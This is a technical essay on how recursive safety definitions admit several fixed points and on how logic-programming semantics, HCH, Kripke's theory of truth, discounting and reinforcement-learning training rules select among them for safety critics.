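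Even the least fixed point shows only that a review is possible. Leaving the file in the tray is a move to an accepted state, so a reviewer who merely stays within the accepted states can put off the check forever. Safety doesn't have this problem, because *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that any policy whose actions all lead into the largest invariant set never fails. For a review to happen, the policy also has to make progress. One way to ensure this is to record the round in which each state entered the least fixed point and always move to a state that entered earlier. The tray entered in round two and the checked file in round one, so the reviewer has to check the file.

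If we don't control the choice, "at least one action" should become "every action". Hasuo calls the two versions "angelic" and "demonic". Under the demonic version, the least fixed point of the example shrinks to {checked}, because a reviewer outside our control might leave the file in the tray every day.

Agents that reason about one another can also defer endlessly. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an infinite line of agents, each of which must press a button unless it is certain that a later agent will, in which case it may press or not. The agents consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The post shows that, whichever agent is asking, the oracle must assign probability one to "this agent or a later one presses the button", but may assign probability zero to every individual press.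 Each agent then relies on the next, and nobody presses the button. A commenter says that the setup lacks a base case. If the line had to end somewhere, the last agent would have nobody to rely on and would press.

A deadline has the same effect. "The reviewer checks this within 30 days" is a safety property, provided the state includes the number of days the file has waited and F contains every file still unchecked when its 30 days run out. Waiting now changes the file's state because the count goes up. A file left in the drawer therefore reaches F after finitely many moves, so the greatest fixed point of Φ excludes it.

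### Nesting the two kinds of fixed point

Many practical requirements combine both kinds of property. Suppose an inspector at r1 checks any vehicle that passes, and the operator wants each vehicle to avoid crashing forever and to keep getting inspections. In the mu-calculus, μ stands for a least fixed point and ν for a greatest one. Bradfield and Walukiewicz give a formula for "infinitely often on some path", and adding the condition on failure gives:

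νY. μX. not F and ((C and ◇Y) or ◇X)

Here C contains only r1, and ◇Y means that at least one action leads into Y. The inner μ requires the vehicle to reach an inspection in finitely many moves. The outer ν requires that after the inspection it can move to a state where the whole requirement holds again. Each wait for an inspection must therefore end, but the inspections may continue forever.

The calculation starts with Y as all six states and X as the empty set. In the first inner round, r1 joins X because the inspector is there and the vehicle can move on to r2, which is in Y. In the second, r2 joins because the vehicle can move from there to r1. The vehicle can't move to r1 or r2 from any other state, so Y becomes {r1, r2}. Repeating the inner calculation with this smaller Y gives the same set, so {r1, r2} is the final answer. The parked car at p is safe, but p is excluded because no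 inspector ever visits it.

The order of the two symbols matters. With μ on the outside and ν on the inside, Bradfield and Walukiewicz's formula means that on some path the good condition holds at every step from some point on. In the example, a vehicle would eventually have to stay at r1, which it can't do, so the answer is the empty set.

If one inspection is enough, the two calculations can run one after the other. The first finds the greatest fixed point of Φ, and the second finds the least set of states from which a vehicle can reach an inspection without leaving that fixed point. Repeated inspections require the nested version because whether a state counts as a successful inspection depends on whether another inspection can follow.

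### Humans consulting HCH

Some recursive definitions have no greatest or least solution to choose. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a human named Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offers it as the best precise specification so far of a person's "enlightened judgment".

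The commenter cousin_it replied that this definition describes a fixed point, that there are probably many, and that some may be strange. For example, HCH might give every question the same "universal answer", which brainwashes the human who reads it into giving that answer too. cousin_it also asked whether a practical approximation would reach the right fixed point. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions if chains of questions can go on forever, even when the human is specified. Christiano wrote that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that it would be unwise to count on a method "magically finding the answer".

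The universal answer resembles "everything is unsafe" in that it ignores the input and reproduces itself perfectly. For Φ, the remedy is to aim for the largest solution, because safe sets have an order and the correct one is at the top under the four premises. The Knaster-Tarski theorem gives no largest solution for written answers, because they have no comparable order and a human's reply may not respond monotonically to the advice behind it. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, any answer is consistent.

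The discussion under the post contains two ways to narrow the choice. One is to start with a model that predicts what the human would say unaided, train a second model to predict what the human would say after consulting the first, and so on. Rafael Harth, who describes this construction, notes that reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds of training. The answers are also not guaranteed to converge. Iteration from {r1}, for example, never does.

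The other way is to make sure that the recursion ends. Richard Kennaway suggests that Hugh ask the machine only questions smaller than the original in some well-ordered sense. Every chain of questions then stops at one that Hugh answers alone, and if Hugh's replies are deterministic, those answers determine all the others. Kennaway doubts that this gains much, because the result is what Hugh would have concluded unaided, just reached faster. Another commenter, Vaniver, considers circular questions, where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Hugh could pass along a record of the questions already in progress, and a copy that could not make progress on its part could report that instead of an answer.

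## Stable models and the refusal of circular support

In Vaniver's variant of HCH, a copy of Hugh caught in a circle of questions could report that it had made no progress. Logic programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver works out what follows from them, treats circles similarly. In its most widely used versions, a statement counts as true only if rules lead to it from established facts, so statements that support only each other don't count as true. Applied to safety, this policy gives the worst consistent answer if the rules derive "safe" and the best one if they derive "unsafe".

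### Rules for "safe"

A rule has a head, an arrow and a body, and its head holds if everything in its body holds. A rule with no body is a fact. In this notation, the recursive definition of safety becomes:

safe(S) ← move(S, T), not failed(S), safe(T)

The commas mean "and". The moves of the six-state example and failed(c) are facts. The "not" is *negation as failure*, so "not failed(p)" holds if nothing in the program yields failed(p), even without proof that p is intact.

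Filling in the moves and the failure leaves six rules:

```
safe(p)  ← safe(p)
safe(q)  ← safe(p)
safe(q)  ← safe(d)
safe(r1) ← safe(r2)
safe(r2) ← safe(r1)
safe(d)  ← safe(c)
```

State q has two rules because either move would be enough, and c has none because it is a failure.

If these rules are read as plain "if" statements, calling all six states safe satisfies every one of them, although nothing supports calling c safe. In 1978 the logician Keith Clark proposed reading all the rules for a statement together as "if and only if". In *Clark's completion* of the program, q is safe if and only if p or d is safe, p is safe if and only if p is safe, and c is not safe. These are the conditions for S = Φ(S), so the completion has exactly four models, the four fixed points.

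*Computing Supported Models via Transformation to Stable Models* (Li and Gupta, 2025) calls the models of a completion *supported models*. In a supported model, every true statement is the head of some rule whose body is also true. A model in which the parked car is safe meets this condition because safe(p) supports itself.

Li and Gupta deliberately use such rules. One of their examples has the rule "infection if infection", similar rules for inflammation and allergy, and further rules that derive symptoms from these conditions. Each of the three conditions can be present or absent, so there are eight supported models, which a doctor could consider as competing hypotheses. Each self-supporting rule therefore leaves a free choice, as with p and the r loop in the six-state example. Having several answers helps a doctor who is gathering hypotheses, but a safety critic has to give one verdict.

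### Why the stable model is empty

For a program without negation, the *stable model* is the smallest set of statements that satisfies all the rules. We build it by starting with nothing and repeatedly adding the head of any rule whose body already holds. With the six rules above, this adds nothing because every body contains a "safe" statement, so the stable model is empty and every state counts as unsafe.

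Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced stable models in 1988 in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*. They prove there that the same happens even in programs with negation, as long as every rule's body contains at least one statement without a "not".

The idea of an *unfounded set* explains what is wrong with the other three fixed points. A set U of statements is unfounded relative to a model M if every rule for a member of U either has a body that is false in M or relies on a member of U. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* reviews a theorem that a model is stable exactly when its only unfounded subset is the empty set.

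In the fixed point {p, q}, the set {safe(p)} is unfounded because the only rule for safe(p) depends on safe(p) itself. The set {safe(q)} is not unfounded, because one of the rules for safe(q) depends only on safe(p), which is true in the model. The verdict on q is justified if the verdict on p is, so the problem is the circular support for safe(p).

Each state in {r1, r2} depends on the other, which makes the set both a valid proof by coinduction and unfounded. Every nonempty fixed point of Φ is unfounded as a whole, because a member can be safe only by moving to another member or to itself. Stable models therefore exclude the sets that coinduction uses to prove safety.

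Lifschitz also describes an equivalent test. The true statements must have an order in which each one has a rule relying only on earlier ones. The loop fails because r1 would have to come both before and after r2.

### Rules for "unsafe"

Now suppose that the rules derive "unsafe" instead, and that a state counts as safe if they do not derive it:

```
unsafe(c)
unsafe(d)  ← unsafe(c)
unsafe(q)  ← unsafe(p), unsafe(d)
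unsafe(p)  ← unsafe(p)
unsafe(r1) ← unsafe(r2)
unsafe(r2) ← unsafe(r1)
safe(S)    ← not unsafe(S)
```

The last line stands for six rules, one for each state. State q now has one rule with two conditions, because q is unsafe only if both of its moves lead to unsafe states. There is also a fact to start from, since c has crashed.

A program with negation can have several minimal models, so the earlier definition of a stable model no longer picks out a single one. Gelfond and Lifschitz instead take a candidate set of true statements, M, and test it in three steps:

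1. Delete every rule that has "not A" in its body for some statement A in M.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The result, called the *reduct*, contains no negation.
3. Find the smallest model of the reduct. M is stable if this model equals M.

Let M be the correct answer, in which c and d are unsafe and the other four states are safe. The first step deletes the rules for safe(c) and safe(d), because M contains unsafe(c) and unsafe(d). The second step turns the other four "safe" rules into facts. In the third step, unsafe(c) is a fact and unsafe(d) follows from it. No other "unsafe" rule applies, because each relies on itself, on its partner in the loop or, for q, on unsafe(p). The smallest model is therefore M, so M is stable.

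The answer "everything is unsafe" fails the test because the first step deletes all six "safe" rules, and the smallest model of the remaining rules contains only unsafe(c) and unsafe(d). The answer that calls only p and q safe also fails, because unsafe(r1) and unsafe(r2) have only each other for support. The answer that calls only the r loop safe fails because unsafe(p) has only itself for support, and unsafe(q) depends on unsafe(p).

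The correct answer is the program's only stable model. Gelfond and Lifschitz note that every *stratified* program has exactly one stable model. A program is stratified if its statements can be arranged in layers so that each "not" refers to a lower layer. Here "unsafe" is the lower layer and "safe" is the upper one. If every state has finitely many actions, the lower layer gives the least fixed point of Ψ, and the complement of that fixed point is the largest safe set.

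The completion doesn't change when we switch from "safe" to "unsafe", because a safe set satisfies S = Φ(S) exactly when its complement is a fixed point of Ψ. The stable model does change:

| What the rules derive | Safe sets allowed by the completion | Safe set in the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" | all four fixed points | the empty set |
| "unsafe" | all four fixed points | {p, q, r1, r2} |

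The answer therefore depends on which of the two verdicts needs a derivation. *Towards a Unifying View on Monotone Constructive Definitions* (Vanbesien, Pollaci and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a list of numbers belongs to a set if its first number is prime and the rest of the list also belongs. The set is empty if membership needs a derivation, but contains every infinite list of primes if non-membership needs one.

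### Judges that depend on each other's rejections

Rules with "not" can give bad results if we apply them too early. The rule "safe(c) if not unsafe(c)" applies before we have derived anything, because unsafe(c) is not yet on the list of derived facts. If we then add the fact unsafe(c), c is both safe and unsafe. In *Safe Inductions*, Bogaerts, Vennekens and Denecker analyse a two-rule program of the same form and recommend delaying such a rule until no later step can make its condition false.

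This happens because the rules are not monotone. Applying them once to the empty set gives both unsafe(c) and safe(c), but applying them to the larger set {unsafe(c)} gives only unsafe(c). The Knaster-Tarski theorem therefore does not guarantee a fixed point. The reduct avoids this problem by evaluating every "not" against the candidate. The remaining rules are monotone, so they have a least model, but that model may not match the candidate. Stratified programs always have exactly one candidate that passes, whereas other programs may have several or none.

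Suppose that two judges each approve a request unless the other does:

```
approves(A) ← not approves(B)
approves(B) ← not approves(A)
```

There are four candidates to test:

| Candidate | Reduct | Smallest model | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither approves | both rules become facts | both approve | no |
| only A approves | approves(A) is a fact | only A approves | yes |
| only B approves | approves(B) is a fact | only B approves | yes |
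| both approve | no rules remain | neither approves | no |

The two stable models have the same structure as the two robots sharing a corridor. Gelfond and Lifschitz remark that because such examples are symmetric, there is hardly any reasonable way to choose between the answers.

The judges' rules are circular too, but each approval depends on the absence of another approval, and an absence needs no derivation. Li and Gupta use this to make every supported model stable. Their method would replace "p is safe if p is safe" with two rules, "p is safe if p is not blocked" and "p is blocked if p is not safe". The completion still allows either verdict on p, but both are now stable. A designer who defines approval as the absence of an objection, and an objection as the absence of approval, would recreate the circular choice that stable models were meant to remove.

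A judge that approves exactly what it rejects has no stable model. Its only rule is "approves if not approves". If the judge doesn't approve in the candidate model, the rule becomes a fact and the judge approves. If the judge does approve in the candidate model, the first step deletes the rule and nothing supports the approval. The completion is also a contradiction. Van den Eede (2026), in *An Infinitary and a Cyclic Sequent Calculus for Non-Monotone Inductive Definitions*, calls such definitions nonsensical or paradoxical.

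Numerical scores can hide the contradiction. If a critic's output is f and its training target is 1 − f, the loss is zero at f = 0.5. For the two judges, the loss is zero whenever their scores add up to 1. Zero loss on such rules therefore doesn't guarantee that a consistent yes-or-no answer exists.

### "Undefined" as a verdict

The *well-founded semantics*, which Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf introduced in 1988, gives every program exactly one answer by allowing a third value, "undefined". Every statement starts as undefined. Two steps then repeat until neither changes anything:

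- If the body of a rule is true, its head becomes true.
- If some undefined statements form an unfounded set, they all become false.

In the program for "unsafe", the first step makes unsafe(c) and then unsafe(d) true. The other four "unsafe" statements form an unfounded set, so the second step makes them false. Applying the first step again then makes those four states safe. No statement remains undefined, and the answer matches the stable model. In the program for "safe", every "safe" statement becomes false. Purely positive circles, such as the one in the parked car example, therefore never leave a statement undefined.

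Neither step applies to the two judges. No rule has a body that is definitely true, and the approvals are not unfounded, since they depend only on absences and not on other approvals. Both approvals stay undefined, as does the approval of the judge that contradicts itself.

Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* shows how defined and undefined answers can occur together. In a two-player game, a position is winning if the player can move to a position that is not winning for the opponent. Position d has no moves, c leads only to d, and a and b lead to each other. In the well-founded model, c is winning, d is not, and a and b are undefined. The game's logic program has two stable models, one in which a is winning and b is not, and one with the reverse. The players would move between a and b forever, so "undefined" corresponds to a draw, whereas each stable model marks one of the two positions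 as winning even though neither player can force a win from it.

This suggests that a safety judge could abstain when its verdict is undefined and pass the case to a person, but it would sometimes abstain unnecessarily. Suppose a system releases a file if either of the two judges approves it. Exactly one judge approves in each stable model, so the system releases the file in both. The well-founded semantics still leaves the release undefined, because it leaves each judge's approval undefined.

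The well-founded answer is much easier to find. For a finite program without variables, computing it takes at most quadratic time, but deciding whether the program has any stable model is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

### Kripke's grounded sentences

Philosophers met the same difficulty in defining truth for sentences that mention truth. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, calls a sentence *grounded* if we can find its truth value by checking the sentences it refers to, then the sentences those refer to, and so on, until we reach sentences that do not mention truth. "This sentence is true" is ungrounded because checking it only leads back to itself. It can consistently be either true or false, much as the parked car can be either safe or unsafe, so it is not paradoxical. Two sentences that each call the other true are like r1 and r2.

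Kripke's smallest fixed point gives these sentences no truth value. *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood* (Fitting, 1994) applies the method behind stable models and counts "this sentence is true" as false, because its only evidence is itself. The liar sentence, "this sentence is false", remains undefined. Fitting points out that a mirror-image theory could prefer truth instead, and does not argue that either preference is correct. The rules for "safe" and "unsafe" present the same choice for the parked car.

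When two statements deny each other, an outside fact can settle which is true. In one of Kripke's examples, Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. If Dean has made at least one other statement about Watergate that is true, Nixon's claim is false. If all of Nixon's other statements about Watergate are also false, Dean's claim is true. Anchor data can settle a safety judgment in a similar way, by adding facts to its rules.

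Kripke concludes that the form of a sentence cannot show whether it will cause a paradox, because that can depend on what other people have said. Similarly, the effect of telling a judge to approve unless a colleague does depends on how the colleague decides. If the colleague has independent grounds for a verdict, the instruction causes no difficulty, but if the colleague has the same instruction, there are two stable answers, each with one judge approving and the other not.

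### Should safety need a derivation?

One objection to deriving "safe" is that it rejects harmless processes that run forever, such as a server that handles requests indefinitely. The objection is correct if we know all the failures and moves, because coinduction is then sound.

Requiring a derivation of safety makes more sense when information is missing, because negation as failure treats anything the program can't derive as false. Suppose someone leaves out the rule for d. If the rules derive "unsafe", d counts as safe because the program can no longer derive that it is unsafe. If the rules derive "safe", leaving one out can never add a state to the safe set. The computer scientist John McCarthy illustrated the danger of the first approach with a school bus at a railway crossing. If the rule is "cross if not train" and "not" means negation as failure, the bus may cross when nobody has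 checked for a train. A better rule requires evidence that no train is coming.

One can often fix such a gap without rejecting every loop. For example, the program could include a rule that any state with no recorded moves is unsafe. State d would then be unsafe again, while the parked car and the loop would stay safe.

Some circles, unlike the r loop, contain no checks. Suppose two software packages are each trusted only because the other's developer vouches for it. Nothing in that circle involves inspecting either package, so in this case it is right to demand outside evidence.

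Researchers disagree about whether to exclude circular support in every case. *Refining Gelfond Rationality Principle* (2025) studies programs whose rules can refer to what the program itself believes. It gives an example in which banning unfounded sets would remove the expected answer.

Bogaerts and colleagues describe a four-rule program whose answer ends up supporting itself. It can be read as a system that clears any request not yet in its log, logs every cleared request, and keeps existing clearances and log entries. A new request is cleared because it is not in the log, and the system then logs it. The original reason for the clearance no longer holds, so only the rule that preserves existing clearances supports it. The semantics Bogaerts and colleagues propose delays derivations until later steps can't undo them, and under it the request is both cleared and logged. The well-founded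 semantics leaves both statements undefined, and the program has no stable model. The rules alone don't determine whether a reason that applied only at the start is enough for the clearance to stand.

### What gradient training computes

For yes-or-no verdicts, the self-consistency loss measures how badly the verdicts violate Clark's completion. It has no term for whether a verdict has a derivation, so gradient training does not compute stable models.

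The choice of which predicate to derive decides the stable model of a logic program, but it doesn't help when training a critic. Suppose a critic outputs g = 1 − f, the degree to which a state is unsafe. Its target is then 1 at a failure state and otherwise the smallest value of g among the next states. Both the output and the target are 1 minus their old values, so the squared error is the same at every state. All four solutions therefore still have zero loss when the critic is trained to predict "unsafe" instead of "safe".

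*Towards end-to-end ASP computation* (2023) reports the same limitation for logic programs represented as vectors. Solving the fixed-point equation finds supported models, but excluding those that are not stable needs additional conditions called *loop formulas*. A *loop* is a set of statements that all depend on one another through the rules. Its loop formula requires that if any member is true, at least one member has support from outside the loop.

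The program for "unsafe" has two loops, {unsafe(p)} and {unsafe(r1), unsafe(r2)}. Neither loop has a rule that could support it from outside, so the loop formulas make all three statements false, and only the correct answer remains. The same method leaves only the empty safe set when applied to the program for "safe".

*Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024) converts loop formulas into a second loss term, so that the total loss is zero exactly at stable models. A safety critic could in principle use such a term to penalise false alarms that support only one another, but the paper leaves open whether searching for stable models with gradients is more efficient than using existing solvers. The number of loops can also be very large. If each of 20 states can stay put or move to any other, every nonempty set of states forms a loop, so there are 1,048,575 loops.

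Loop formulas are unnecessary when the rules contain no circular or otherwise endless chains of dependence. *Positive Dependency Graphs Revisited* (2022) includes a theorem that every supported model is then stable. The theorem doesn't help with safety, because a system without endless paths has no state that can avoid failure forever, and the only fixed point is the empty safe set.

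## How the update rule, the starting point and discounting choose

The self-consistency loss is zero for any score shared across the loop between r1 and r2, so the score a critic reaches depends on how the training program updates the scores, where they start, and whether it shrinks the targets slightly at each step.

### One loop, several training rules

Suppose an untrained critic scores state r1 at 0.9 and state r2 at 0.3. A score of 0.5 or more counts as safe. Each state's target is the other's current score.

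| Update rule | Final score of r1 | Final score of r2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, both states together | 0.6 | 0.6 | safe |
| Full replacement, r1 first | 0.3 | 0.3 | unsafe |
| Full replacement, r2 first | 0.9 | 0.9 | safe |
| Full replacement, both at once | swaps forever | swaps forever | alternates |

With a step size of 0.1, r1 moves a tenth of the way from 0.9 to 0.3 and r2 moves a tenth of the way from 0.3 to 0.9, which gives 0.84 and 0.36. Each update keeps the sum at 1.2 and shrinks the gap by a fifth, so both scores approach 0.6. Full replacement in sequence overwrites one score before the program has used it, so both end up equal to the other score. Replacing both at once swaps them.

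The step size can change the verdict too. If the program updates r1 first, then r2, and moves each score a fraction α of the way to its target, both scores end at (0.9(1 − α) + 0.3)/(2 − α), which is 0.58 when α is 0.1 and 0.47 when α is 0.6.

The mix of training data can also change which solution training selects. Suppose the move out of r1 appears three times as often as the move out of r2, and the program takes small steps. Reinforcement-learning programs usually treat the target as a constant and adjust only the score being trained. Under that rule, r1 moves three times as far as r2, and both scores end at 0.45, which is unsafe. If the gradient also passes through the target, every example moves both scores by the same amount, and they still end at 0.6.

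*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) studies games in which a player tries to reach a goal and loops similarly allow more than one set of values. Iteration from above stops at the highest possible values unless the program first merges each loop into a single state.

### States with no error to correct

Because the parked car's target is its own score, training on examples of p never changes that score. The score comes from the network's initial settings or from changes that training makes to fit other inputs.

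If every state starts with the same score and the program applies full replacement exactly, the safe states keep that score and the doomed ones fall to 0. Starting at 1 or 0 is therefore the familiar iteration from the top or the bottom. Starting at 0.4 leaves safe states at 0.4 and doomed states at 0, so the critic separates them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 labels them all unsafe. It's therefore worth trying a lower threshold before concluding that a critic has learned the trivial solution.

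*Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) describes a common way to check an iterative calculation, which is to run it from the lowest and highest starting points at once. When the equation has a single solution, the two runs converge to it from below and above. With Φ, they never meet on truly safe states, where one run stays at 0 and the other at 1.

A neighbour's starting score can also determine whether p counts as safe. Suppose p starts at 0.2 and q at 0.9, and the critic has already learned that d is unsafe, so the target for q is the score of p. If the program treats targets as constants, q falls to 0.2 and both states count as unsafe. If the gradient passes through the target, the two scores meet at 0.55 and both states count as safe.

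One can remove the dependence on the starting point by adding a small pull towards zero that fades during training. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) introduced such a scheme, and Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions*, extended it to learning rates that shrink to zero. Each update is

x ← (1 − β)(x + α(f(x) − x))

Here f is the recursive rule, α is the learning rate and β is the pull. If β shrinks faster than α but its values still sum to infinity, the scores converge to the least fixed point from any starting point. This holds for every monotone f that never increases the distance between two inputs.

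This pull gives the answer "everything is unsafe" when applied to safety scores, but the correct answer when applied to *risk*, where 1 means unsafe. The scores above give risks of 0.1 and 0.7 on the loop, an average of 0.4. If both states update at the same time and β takes the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the average falls to 0.004 after 99 updates. The risk at d stays close to 1 because each update brings in risk from the crash again.

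Baldan and colleagues also treat the case where the program has only estimates of f. One of their examples fits the parked car. The true rule leaves the risk unchanged, while the nth estimate adds a crash probability of 1/n, as a model trained on little data might. With β equal to 1/n, a risk that starts at 1 never converges to 0 if the learning rate levels off above zero, but it does if the learning rate shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/n. Early errors in the model can therefore leave a parked car with a false alarm, even though those errors vanish.

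### Discounting pulls unsupported scores to zero

Discounting multiplies the score of the next state by a number γ slightly below 1. It makes the solution unique, and which solution that is depends on what the critic predicts. Let i be 1 at a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and compare two equations, where r′ and v′ are the scores of the next states:

- risk: r = i + (1 − i) γ min r′
- safety: v = (1 − i) γ max v′

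The parked car's risk must satisfy r = γr, whose only solution is r = 0. The loop's risk is also 0, and so is q's, because q can move to p. The crash has risk 1, and d has risk γ. The states with zero risk are therefore {p, q, r1, r2}, the largest safe set.

The safety equation has no positive term, so the parked car must satisfy v = γv, which makes its safety 0. Every other state also gets 0, so the only solution rates everything as unsafe.

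With discounting, as with stable models, predicting "safe" and predicting "unsafe" select opposite ends of the range. In both cases, a verdict with only circular support defaults to zero.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves a more general form of the result for risk, where the critic uses the worst of several possible next states. The solution is γᴺ, where N is the number of moves until the first failure under the best policy, so it is 0 exactly when N is infinite. Repeated updates reach this solution from any starting scores.

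The proof works only if a best action exists. In the earlier example of infinitely many corridors, the discounted risks of the actions get arbitrarily close to 0, so the starting state has zero discounted risk even though every action leads to a crash.

Discounting makes distant failures nearly disappear. At γ = 0.99, a certain crash 1,000 moves away has a discounted risk of about 0.00004. A neural network with errors of even 0.001 cannot distinguish that from zero, though exact arithmetic can. With a threshold of 0.5, the critic labels a state safe whenever the crash is 69 or more moves away.

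Raising γ to 0.999 lifts the score to 0.37, but training takes about ten times as many rounds to settle. If all risks start at 1, the risk on a harmless loop after n rounds is γⁿ, which is also the true score of a guaranteed crash n moves away. So for any γ, it takes more than n rounds to tell the two apart.

In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar defend discounting by arguing that a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. That is reasonable for a designer deciding what to repair first, but a poor fit for a critic whose output has to show whether failure is still avoidable, since the last chance to avoid a failure may come long before the failure itself.

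Random moves add another difficulty because the score then mixes probability with delay. At γ = 0.999, a risk of 0.37 could mean a certain crash in 1,000 moves or a 37% chance of crashing on the next one. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses γᴺ for deterministic systems and a separate safety critic to estimate probabilities in random ones.

### The discounted safety Bellman equation

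Robots usually have more information than whether they have crashed. A sensor can measure the margin g, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative at failure states. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used margins to connect reinforcement learning with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for computing which states can avoid failure. Their discounted safety Bellman equation, which earlier gave the parked car its single solution V = g, is:

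V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

V estimates the smallest margin on the best path from s, and a positive value means s is safe. The first term includes a measurement in every state's update on every round, so the values on a loop never depend only on each other. For example, if the margin is 2 metres at r1 and 1 metre at r2, the only solution at γ = 0.99 is 1.01 at r1 and 1 at r2. As γ approaches 1, both values approach 1 metre, the smallest margin on the loop.

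*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current margin counts. A vehicle that is about to crash therefore gets credit for the chance that the episode ends before the crash.

This credit can make a doomed state look safe. Suppose the margin is 5 metres on every move before a certain crash, and −1 metre at the crash. The value N moves before the crash is 5 − 6γᴺ. At γ = 0.99 this becomes positive at N = 19, so the critic labels the vehicle safe 19 or more moves before the crash. Margins usually shrink as an obstacle approaches, which makes the error smaller, but the equation doesn't require them to. The guarantee that a consistent critic's only errors are false alarms doesn't apply, because the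 solution is no longer a fixed point of Φ.

Hsu and colleagues obtain a guarantee in the cautious direction for a different task, where the system must reach a target while avoiding failure. If an episode ends early, the system has usually not reached its target, so the interruption counts as a failure. Discounting can therefore only shrink the set of states that the critic accepts, and this set approaches the correct one as γ approaches 1.

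The table compares the solutions for a parked car with a margin of 5 metres and for a state N moves before an inevitable crash, using the margins above. The last row is for one of the newer equations discussed below.

| Equation | Parked car | N moves before a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score without discounting | any score | 0 |
| Discounted safety score | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted risk | 0 | γᴺ |
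| Discounted safety Bellman equation | 5 | 5 − 6γᴺ |
| Discounted margins | 0 | −γᴺ |

### Alternatives from 2026

In Fisac's equation, training is stable only if the discount factor γ is below 1, but the values are accurate only if γ is close to 1. Programs therefore often raise γ gradually during training. Several papers from 2026 propose methods intended to avoid this trade-off.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount each future margin before taking the smallest. For avoiding failure in discrete time, this amounts to V = min{ g, γ max V′ }. Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so a state has a negative value exactly when it is doomed, whatever the discount. But the value still shrinks toward zero as the failure gets further away. An unavoidable crash 1,000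 moves away has a value of about −0.00004 at γ = 0.99, so a network has to learn the same tiny gap as with discounted risk. Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, prove a similar exactness result for reaching a target safely under worst-case disturbances.

λ-Reachability, Chen and colleagues' method for humanoid robots, uses one number to control stability and another to control accuracy. It follows a recorded path for a random number of moves, 1/(1 − λ) on average, and takes the worst safety signal along the way. After n moves, it includes the critic's estimate for the last state with probability δⁿ, and otherwise assumes the safest possible future. When λ and δ are both 0.99, the average path is 100 moves long and the target includes the critic's estimate only about half the time, so an error in the critic shrinks by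 about half per round, compared with 1% for ordinary discounting at 0.99. They prove that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1.

One can also avoid discounting by limiting the time horizon. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, start at the end of a fixed period, where the value is simply the margin, and work backwards one time slice at a time. Each new slice satisfies

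W(s) = min{ g(s), (1 − β) V_later(s) + β max W(s′) }

V_later comes from the slice that training has already finished, so it serves as a fixed outside label. The number β depends on how finely the program divides time and space, and is one half when the two steps are equal. Lee and colleagues prove that the result converges to the undiscounted value as both steps shrink. This value covers only the chosen period, so it doesn't account for a crash just after the end. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also trains over a bounded period and needs no discount for stability, but keeps one as an option because it can give a denser training signal.

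*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the smallest margin with a running cost that is added up over time. This is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the value is still negative on exactly the states from which the system can enter the set of interest.

### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop continuous values from the recursion and return to sets. Their method learns from a fixed collection of recorded moves, without trying anything new in the world. It begins with K₀, the set of all states that aren't failures, and repeatedly removes states:

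Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ with an action that leads into Kₖ with certainty

This is iteration of Φ from the top, so Kₖ contains the states from which the system can stay safe for k more moves.

Their first theorem states that these sets shrink to the viability kernel, the largest safe set. It requires K₀ to be closed, the set of actions to be compact, and the next-state probabilities to vary continuously with the state and action. Compactness means that any infinite sequence of actions has a subsequence approaching some available action. This rules out the example with infinitely many corridors, because the ever longer corridors don't approach one that lasts forever.

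#### Learning the sets from data

At each layer k, the program freezes the previous set and labels each recorded move 1 if it caused no violation and ended in that set, and 0 otherwise. A new network then learns to predict the label from the starting state. Because the labels are always 0 or 1, a crash 50 moves away produces as strong a signal as one 2 moves away.

A state may have several recorded actions, only one of which leads to safety. Averaging their labels would make the state look unsafe, so the loss gives positive labels 199 times the weight of negative ones. A calibration step then corrects for this weighting and estimates the share of recorded actions that continue safely. The program keeps the state if that share is at least 10%.

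If the program wrongly keeps a doomed state, a later layer can still remove it. But if it wrongly removes a safe state, that state never returns, and later layers may also remove states that depended on it. In the six-state example, wrongly removing p removes q at the next layer.

Wang and Zhang limit this damage with *protected witnesses*. If the recording shows at least k consecutive safe moves from a state, that state remains in the set at layer k regardless of the network's output. This protection ends when k exceeds the length of the recorded safe run, so it can't establish that a vehicle will be safe forever.

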